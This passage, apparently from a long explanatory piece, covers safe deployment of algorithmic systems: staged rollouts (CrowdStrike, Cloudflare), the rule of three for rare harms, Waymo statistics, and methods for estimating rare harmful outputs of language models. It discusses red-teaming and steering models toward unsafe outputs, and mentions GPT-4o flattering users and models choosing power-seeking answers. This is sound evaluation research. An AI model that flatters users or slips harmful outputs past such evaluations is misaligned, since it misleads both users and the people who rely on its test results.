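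They tested the method on simulated data and on records from a large randomised trial of stroke treatments. In the simulation with the clearest improvements, their schedule with a budget of 0.01 achieved 82% of the gain from constant updating, compared with 53% for updates at fixed intervals. They also show mathematically that stricter safety slows improvement surprisingly little over a long period, because each tenfold cut in the budget lengthens the wait between updates by roughly the same amount, instead of making it ten times as long.

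This is much more favourable than the growth calculation, mainly because Zhou and colleagues assume that training data keep arriving whichever version is in use. Waiting therefore improves the next version without exposing anyone to it. They also count how often an update is worse but not by how much, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A slightly worse version and a disastrous one use up the same amount of the budget. Even the hypothetical dosing system that causes less nausea but three times as much serious harm could count as a safe update.

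### When stages are skipped

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without staging it. The company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the update crashed about 8.5 million devices, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations, so the disruption was widespread.

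CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to other customers. But it sent small files of patterns for recognising attacks to everyone at once so that it could respond quickly to new threats, and the faulty update was one of these files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the patterns had 21 fields, while the program that read them received only 20 values. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked because their 21st field accepted anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to require a specific value there. The success of the earlier updates was therefore no evidence about this fault, however many computers had received them.

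Staging would probably have worked very well here, because the crashes were immediate and easy to notice. A first stage of 1% would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to be back online. The company now sends these files to increasingly large groups and waits to check for problems before each new group.

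A similar failure occurred at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether each visitor is a person or a program, and every few minutes it sent a new file of inputs for the model to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a database change made the file too large for the software that read it, and many websites were unavailable for about three hours (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had been introducing the database change gradually, but each new file went to the whole network at once. Because only part of the database had changed, good and bad files alternated at first, which led the engineers to suspect an attack.

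Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare made another change through a system that did not release changes in stages. For about 25 minutes, the change disrupted customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The company had already begun to extend staging to such changes but had not finished. By 2026, it was releasing most of them gradually, with automatic checks that reverse a change if errors rise. Such checks catch only the problems they measure. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model flattered users, a problem that OpenAI's tests before release had not been set up to catch. For some services, Cloudflare now sends changes to its free customers before its paying ones. This keeps early failures away from the most critical websites, but free customers are not a random sample, so a fault in a feature that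 only paying customers use would not appear until the later stages.

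## Rare harms and the size of trial needed to exclude them

The growth calculation for a staged release relied on an upper bound of 3/N for a harm that nobody has suffered in N cases. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To derive it, suppose that each case independently causes harm with probability p. The chance that n cases in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

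(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a trial of n cases would show at least one harm more than 95% of the time.

If none of the n patients in a trial is harmed, the 95% upper bound on the risk of harm is about 3/n, and the 99% bound is about 4.6/n. If one patient is harmed, the 95% bound rises to 4.7/n, and if two are, to 6.3/n.

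Suppose the hospital group wants to rule out a thousandfold overdose rate higher than 1 in 100,000. It then needs 300,000 cases without such an overdose, or 30% of a year's decisions.

| Rate to exclude | Harm-free cases needed | Share of the group's yearly decisions | Harms expected if the rate is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3% | 3 |
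| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30% | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300% | 3 |

The last column is always 3, because the number of cases is 3 divided by the rate, and multiplying by the rate gives 3 again. So if the system is exactly as dangerous as the group fears, a trial large enough to exclude that danger would harm three patients on average. A stricter limit makes the trial longer but doesn't change this number. That harm would be acceptable in exchange for the information if it were nausea, but probably not if it were death.

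An acceptable system can also easily fail the trial. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that none of 300,000 patients will be harmed. For an 80% chance of no harm, the true rate has to be about 1 in 1.3 million, a thirteenth of the limit.

The rule assumes that the trial's patients resemble later ones and that staff record every harm. If they record only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, so strictly speaking the count restarts after each update. Finally, it assumes that harms occur independently, which is false when one fault harms many patients at once.

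For a harm that also occurs under the baseline policy, the group needs to compare the rates under the two policies instead. Doctors' doses already seriously harm 1 patient in 10,000. The group would need about 235,000 patients with the system and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, using an ordinary test at the 5% level. If the rate had doubled, the trial would seriously harm about 24 additional patients.

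### Clean results from chatbot tests

The same arithmetic applies when a developer sends harmful requests to a language model and it refuses all of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight public sets of test questions. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 requests, so a model that refuses them all has an upper bound on its failure rate of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The largest set has 2,100 questions and gives a bound of 0.14%, about 1 in 700. A tester would need 299,572 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a model that fails once in 100,000 requests.

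Kaur also works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Compare a worrying harm rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The probability of a clean result under the worrying rate, divided by its probability under the acceptable rate, is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

A Λ of 1 means the result is not evidence either way. With 520 requests, p = 1 in 100 and r = ½, Λ is 0.07, so a person who thought both rates equally likely would give the worrying rate a probability of 7% after a clean result. With p = 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. A single observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result only when p is below about 1.3 in 1,000.

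To reduce Λ to a required value τ, the tester needs about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) requests. If the number of requests is limited, there is therefore a harm rate below which a clean result cannot reduce Λ to τ. With a limit of 100,000 requests, r = ½ and τ = ½, this rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

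The mathematics is sound, but the ceiling is an assumption about cost. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and a ceiling of a million would lower the boundary to 1.4 in a million. Chatbot testers, unlike hospitals running trials on patients, can keep raising the ceiling as computing gets cheaper.

In practice, the bounds are often looser than these figures because many test requests are variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 requests are then worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. (Kaur treats this as an approximation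 and recommends modelling the correlation directly.)

A published count can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 test prompts. The company had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is what matters to users.

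The requests also have to resemble those that users will send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries and found that the benchmark requests were over three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. That is partly intentional, since these benchmarks imitate attackers and the real queries came from ordinary users. But finding no harm with one kind of request puts no upper bound on the rate of harm for another kind, unless there is reason to think the model treats them alike.

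### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aircraft software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. A common target for the most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without failure, which is about 342,000 years for one computer or 342 years for a thousand. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical test can establish reliability this high. Running several separately written versions of a program does not solve the problem, because showing how rarely they fail together takes just as long.

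Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that, for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a period without failure gives only about even odds that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. If every possible rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m cases are harm-free after n harm-free cases is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300,000 harm-free patients, the hospital group would have only a 30% chance that the year's other 700,000 decisions cause no harm. This starting assumption is too pessimistic for most real systems, because it treats a harm rate of 50% as just as likely as a tiny one. However, any more favourable assumption needs evidence from outside the trial.

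In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

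Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In the four cities it has reported on for longest, it added about 92 million miles in six months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about a year and a half. That mileage is now achievable, but Waymo's evidence comes from a deployment, in which it carried paying passengers on public roads.

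Waymo estimates that its cars were involved in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply 3 such crashes where 58 would have been expected. A calculation from these counts, treating the human rate as exact, gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99% fewer. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, a reduction of 82% with an interval of 79% to 85%. The first interval is fairly wide because it is based on only three crashes, but it is still far from zero because the reduction is so large.

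Deaths are harder. In the version of its safety page with data up to December 2025, Waymo explained that 170.7 million miles were not enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, so it did not report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths at all would therefore barely exclude the human rate. (The national rate is only a rough guide, as it includes motorways and country roads.)

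All these figures pool many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal in vehicle safety research, since splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. It approves each new version through a separate safety review. This is reasonable, but the pooled record is evidence of the latest version's safety only as far as the review can be trusted to catch a worse version. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

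TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports some independent confirmation from an outside study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That 68% reduction is smaller than the 82% in Waymo's injury figures, but the difference between about 64 crashes and the 203 expected at the human rate is far too large to be due to chance.

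### Starting from prior evidence

A group that already has good reason to think a system is safe should need fewer cases to confirm it. Bayesian statistics makes this exact by combining a *prior*, the probabilities someone assigns before the trial, with the trial's results. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, apply this method to software that lands aircraft in a simulator. After each landing, they update the prior and then approve the software, reject it or continue testing. They point out that 200 successes in 200 landings are much stronger evidence than 10 in 10, although the success rate is 100% in both cases. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate exceeds 99% is about 10% after the 10 landings and 87% after the 200.

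For very rare harms, the result of a Bayesian calculation depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody knows. Littlewood and other researchers on critical software therefore developed *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor commits to only one or two statements, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them is least favourable to the system.

Suppose the hospital group's assessors are 90% sure, before any patient gets the system's doses, that its rate of thousandfold overdoses is at most 1 in a million. They want to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in a million and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 100,000, where a dangerous system is most likely to get through the trial unnoticed. After n harm-free cases, the odds that the system is safe are

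[θ / (1 − θ)] · e^(n(L − ε))

where θ is the assessors' initial confidence, L is the limit of 1 in 100,000 and ε is 1 in a million. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 83,000 cases instead of 300,000. If the rate were at the limit, a trial of that size would be expected to cause 0.8 harms instead of three.

The saving disappears quickly as the initial confidence falls. At 80% the group needs 173,000 cases, and at 50% it needs 327,000, which is more than under the rule of three. If the evidence justified only 50% initial confidence but the assessors claimed 90%, then after 83,000 harm-free cases they would be 95% sure when they should be 68% sure. The group therefore has to base its initial confidence on evidence it can defend rather than on the developer's optimism. A proof that the ordering software rejects any dose above a fixed maximum would count, and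 good results from shadow operation might too.

### Concentrating on dangerous cases

Most patients in a trial reveal little about a rare harm because they were never at risk of it. Suppose that only patients with severe kidney disease, who make up 1% of the total, can suffer a serious side effect. To show that the rate among all patients is at most 1 in 100,000, testers need to show that it is at most 1 in 1,000 among kidney patients, which takes 3,000 of them instead of 300,000 patients of all kinds. But if the rate is at that limit, an average of three patients will still be harmed. Testing only high-risk patients therefore saves time and money, but it doesn't reduce the number harmed unless the cases are simulated or replayed.

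This assumes that the other 99% are safe. For some software, engineers can prove it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens for 0.57% of inputs. A program that analyzes the monitor's code proves that the monitor handles every smaller input correctly. The tester then samples only the remaining inputs, where each test is 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs. In the paper's experiments on programs with rare failures, this method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling.

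The method also requires the tester to know how often each kind of input occurs in use, and the code has to be simple enough to reason about. Large neural networks and patients' bodies are too complex for this kind of reasoning. A hospital can only argue from medical knowledge that a side effect is confined to kidney patients, and if the side effect also occurs in other patients, the bound is wrong.

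Developers of driverless cars can recreate dangerous situations in a simulator. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes, which would take hundreds of millions of miles to gather on the road. But it covers only the kinds of crash that human drivers have, and a driverless car may have others.

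Simulation can also measure an overall crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator of ordinary traffic in which researchers ran about 6,000 tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles. This is around 2,000 times the human rate of 1.86 per million miles. However, the simulator told the software exactly where every other road user was, so the tests left out errors in detecting them. Showing that a much better system matches the human rate would take about 1.6 million simulated miles without a crash, and by then the accuracy of the simulator would matter more than the number of miles.

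For language models, skilled testers can look for dangerous cases by adapting each request to the last answer. Kaur shows that this can be very efficient if the testers usually succeed against an unsafe model and usually fail against a safe one. With success rates of 90% and 10%, one failed attempt to break a model is as informative as a clean run of roughly 4,400 ordinary requests, assuming, as before, harm rates of 1 and 0.5 in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring the real ones requires a reference model known to be unsafe. If testers also succeeded against 90% of safe models, a failed attempt would not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. A series of adapted requests counts as one trial, however long it is, because each request depends on the previous answers.

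### Extrapolating from near-failures

Hydrologists use a statistical method called *extreme value theory* to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from much shorter records, based on how the largest observed floods increase with the length of the record. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models.

The method works because the same request can produce different answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A test with no failures thus still contains near-failures, which are the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. The forecast, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps:

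1. Draw a sample of requests, say 1,000, from those expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of requests that score at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the top score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, through these ten points.
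5. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as 1 in 100,000, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability.

The double logarithm in step 2 means that, when each probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent on the fitted line shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The model would then give the dangerous answer to the worst request in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time, although nobody has seen it do so.

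Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect the straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this pattern.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two versions of Claude and the corresponding models before safety training. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests, which they call the worst-query risk. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to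 all the scores.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, yet the average error was even larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these misses probably mattered little, since the average gap between forecast and true probability was under 0.02, and a forecast of one in a trillion is harmless when the true probability is one in a billion. Larger samples improved accuracy. With 900 requests used to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

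Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer when the model answers each request once. This chance can be high even if each request is very unlikely to produce a dangerous answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63%.

In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. Counting every answer that contains useful instructions requires sampling each request at least a hundred times. In a smaller test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also applied the method to ordinary instructions that set up a model as a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely the worst of these was to make the model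 choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, but real attackers change their requests when earlier ones fail. The forecasts also extend to at most about a thousand times the sample size. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of requests, but they could not check this. One unusual request can also skew a line fitted to ten points.

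The hospital group could try something similar with near-misses, for example by plotting how far the system's most extreme doses exceed the recommended maximum. This might forecast moderate overdoses quite well. It would not predict a confusion between micrograms and milligrams, because extrapolation works only for failures that also occur in milder forms, and this fault jumps straight from a correct dose to one a thousand times too high.

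### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when the probability of eliciting a behavior is tiny. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less compute. It first shows how often a single sample misses a model's capacity for harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when it answered each 10,000 times.

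Their method makes an unsafe version of the model, samples from that, and corrects for the difference. To make the unsafe version, they record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add it back while the model is writing. They then blend the result with the original model so that the two do not differ too much. The estimate for one request is

estimated probability = (1/k) · Σ hᵢ · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

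where k is the number of sampled answers, hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability that the real model would write that answer, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version would. This is the same idea as weighting old medical records by how likely the doctor was to give each dose.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so once in 10, with each harmful answer 1,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version. In 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate for the real model is 50 / 1,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the real model would most likely include no harmful ones. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method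 also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it helped most where these were rare.

They then used it to study wording by having another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. So a tester who measures the risk from one wording extremely precisely may still know very little about the risk in use.

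Measuring many wordings works better. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict accurately how likely the worst of the rest was to exceed various levels of risk. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" requests were variations of ones already measured, and there were only a little over twice as many unseen requests as measured ones. This is much easier than predicting the worst of a billion new requests.

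Like the weighting of old records, the method needs overlap. If the unsafe version rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the real model would, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single exchanges with small models that answer without first reasoning step by step. They also needed access to the models' internal workings, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have. Another AI model classified the answers as harmful or safe, so any harmful answer it missed counted as safe.

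## Effects that appear only when many follow the same advice

The methods so far mostly assume that cases are separate, so a result from 1% of users also holds for the rest. This assumption can fail even when the trial is well run and its result is correct. Users may interfere with each other, or the advice may change the records that people use to judge it. One flaw may also affect everybody at once, and some harm may take longer to develop than the trial lasts.

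In a simple example, a main road takes 30 minutes however many drivers use it, and a side road takes 20 + N/100 minutes, where N is the number of drivers a navigation app diverts there. If the app diverts 100 drivers, the side road takes 21 minutes and each saves 9 minutes. If it diverts 1,000, both roads take 30 minutes and nobody saves time. If it diverts 3,000, the side road takes 50 minutes and each diverted driver loses 20 minutes.

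Suppose that when N of a city's 10,000 drivers follow the same advice, each of them saves 10 − N/100 minutes. A trial with 1% of drivers would find a saving of 9 minutes each, but if 30% followed the advice, each would lose 20 minutes. Repeating the trial every day for a year would make the 9-minute figure more precise but would not help predict the loss at 30%. The total saving, N × (10 − N/100) minutes, is highest when 500 drivers follow the advice and save 5 minutes each.

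Trying two different shares of drivers would help. If 100 drivers save 9 minutes each and 300 save 7, a straight line through these points correctly predicts that the saving will disappear at 1,000. Real traffic is harder to extrapolate because it may slow gradually and then suddenly jam.

The release algorithm of Li and colleagues assumes that this interference does not occur. It can also occur in hospitals when patients share a supply. If a dosing system recommends double doses of a scarce drug, the pharmacy can probably provide them for 1% of patients but not for all.

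### Measuring the effect on everyone else

In the road example, the drivers who stay on the main road are unaffected, but often the comparison group suffers too, which makes the new policy look better than it is. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues tested for this with a job counselling programme for young graduates in France (*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, 2013). Counselling might help them find work, or it might only move them ahead of other graduates who want the same jobs.

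The researchers used a *two-stage design*. They first randomly assigned each of 235 areas the share of eligible jobseekers (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) who would be offered counselling. They then randomly chose which eligible jobseekers in each area would get the offer.

According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, jobseekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than those without an offer in the same area. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than jobseekers in areas with no counselling. The offer therefore raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points compared with those areas, which is too little to distinguish from zero. In extremely competitive job markets, jobseekers without an offer were 7.7 points worse off. After twelve months,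 even the gain over others in the same area had disappeared.

An ordinary trial within each area would have detected the 2.5 points but missed the displacement. The two-stage design is less precise, because the crucial comparison is between 235 areas rather than nearly 30,000 people, and only about a fifth of the areas had no counselling.

### Clusters and switchbacks

A *cluster design* gives the new policy to whole groups of people who mainly affect each other, such as all the drivers in a city, and compares them with other whole groups. People in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, so this design needs the same correction as chatbot requests written from one template. If each hospital has 1,000 patients and the correlation between outcomes within a hospital is 0.01, a trial that assigns whole hospitals would need about eleven times as many patients as one that assigns patients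 individually.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, ran both designs at once on Airbnb to see how much the choice of design matters. They clustered homes that the same guests tended to look at, then randomised individual homes in a quarter of the clusters and whole clusters in the rest. The first test compared higher and lower booking fees for the homes of long-standing hosts. Randomising individual homes exaggerated how many bookings higher fees lost, because guests could switch from a more expensive home to a cheaper one nearby. Holtz and colleagues attribute at least 32.6% of the estimated effect to interference.

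Their second test was of a new version of the algorithm that recommends prices to hosts. With individual randomisation, the new version seemed to reduce bookings, but with cluster randomisation the loss was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The best estimate is that 54% of the apparent loss came from interference, but the difference between the two designs could be due to chance. The test was too small to detect anything but very severe interference, partly because the new recommendations changed the behaviour of only some hosts.

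If there are too few clusters to compare, a *switchback experiment* can compare each one with itself. A whole city gets the new policy in some periods and the old one in others, in random order. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes this as one of the most common designs in the technology sector, including in ride-hailing. Its main difficulty is *carryover*, when the effect of one period lasts into the next. A traffic jam usually clears in a few hours, so a navigation company can switch policies from day to day, but a hospital cannot do the same with a drug that stays in the body for weeks.

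Switchbacks can also be surprisingly imprecise. Sergei Pankratev of the delivery company DoorDash gives an approximate formula for the variance of the estimated effect. In Pankratev (2026), *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, it has two parts:

variance ≈ 4σ² / N + 4σₛ² · (1 + c²) / (J · H)

N is the number of orders, J the number of areas and H the number of periods. σ² is the total variance between orders, and σₛ² is the part that orders in the same area or period share, for example because it is raining. c measures how unevenly orders are spread across areas and periods (the standard deviation of the order counts divided by their mean). The first term is the variance of an ordinary trial.

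In Pankratev's example, there are 20 orders per area and period on average, 20% of the variance is shared, and c is 1.5. The second term is 13 times the first, so the experiment needs 14 times as much data as an ordinary trial. Collecting ten times as many orders in the same areas and periods would reduce the variance by only about 6%. To reduce it substantially, the company has to add areas or periods, or predict the shared part and subtract it.

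### When a prediction changes the outcome

A traffic forecast can change the traffic. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Such predictions can negate or fulfil themselves, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*.

Recommending a side road because it is fast makes it slow if enough drivers follow the advice. If 3,000 drivers follow an app that relies on the previous day's travel times, the app sends all of them down the side road on Monday, and the trip takes 50 minutes. On Tuesday it sends none of them there, so the road is empty, and on Wednesday it sends all of them down it again.

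Engineers often respond to such errors by retraining the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues prove conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a *performatively stable* point, where the predictions are right about the outcomes they bring about. In the road example, this happens when 1,000 drivers take the side road. The app correctly predicts that both roads take 30 minutes, so no driver has a reason to switch. But nobody saves any time, whereas diverting 500 drivers would save 2,500 minutes in total. A stable model can also predict badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a toy example in which retraining settles on the worst possible model, judged by each model's errors on the data it brings about.

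A self-fulfilling prediction is more dangerous because the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. The model predicts poor survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which kill sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefited from it.

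In a made-up example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. Before the hospital uses the model, it treats everyone, and 100 of the 200 patients survive. Once it uses the model, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy, and only 80 of the 200 survive. The model's AUROC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because more of the deaths are now among the patients for whom it predicted death. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

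Conversely, if a model warns of sepsis and doctors prevent it, the warning counts as a false alarm and the AUROC falls. In the preprint of the same paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) suggest that this gives a new way to interpret results such as the low AUROC that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's sepsis model. The AUROC alone cannot show whether a model is failing or helping doctors prevent sepsis.

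In the radiotherapy example, comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal the harm, since the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive but only 20% do. But engineers might mistake this gap for an ordinary change in the patients and retrain the model. It would then correctly predict 20%, and the hospital would have no recent data showing that radiotherapy could have doubled that figure.

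Similar problems can arise in intensive care without any AI. If doctors predict that a patient in a coma will do badly and withdraw life support for that reason, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the effect on medical knowledge, since doctors cannot learn from a wrong prediction if acting on it makes it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a model might cause the same problem by ruling out ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for stem-cell transplant patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Nobody would then notice if ECMO improved enough to save these patients.

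Shadow operation avoids the feedback but cannot show the effects of acting on the predictions. The preprint recommends a cluster-randomised trial in which some caregivers have the model and others do not. The hospital should then compare patient survival between the two groups, however accurate the model appears.

### One flaw shared by a million patients

Suppose the hospital group treats 1,000,000 patients a year and can choose between two dosing systems. With the first, each patient has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, so about 100 patients are harmed a year. The second normally harms nobody, but each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single flaw will harm all 1,000,000 patients. Its expected harm is also 100 patients a year.

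A one-year trial of the first system with half the patients would reveal about 50 harms. The same trial of the second would find no harm in 9,999 years out of 10,000. Applying the rule of three to those 500,000 unharmed patients would give an upper bound of 6 in a million, although the true average is 100 in a million. The rule fails because all the patients depend on the same event, so they count as one observation. To show that the yearly chance of the flaw is below 1 in 10,000, the group would need about 30,000 years without it, no matter how many patients it included each year.

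In a *correlated failure*, many cases go wrong together because they share one cause, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update. Human doctors are partly protected from this because they don't all make the same mistake at the same time. That protection weakens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, which is called *algorithmic monoculture*.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when decision-makers all use the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse even in normal times, not only in an occasional disaster. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list, and the firm that hires second takes the second name. If that firm ranked the candidates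 itself, it might notice a good candidate whom the algorithm had placed too low.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for rankings that meet two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than two firms' own rankings but leads to worse hires on average when both firms use it than when neither does. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so a trial at one firm would correctly find that it helps that firm.

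The proof does not show that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a variety of algorithms gives better information than a single one, as long as the single one is no more accurate than the others. The case for variety is therefore much weaker if the hospital group has to choose between one excellent dosing system and five mediocre ones.

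### How much the mistakes of different models overlap

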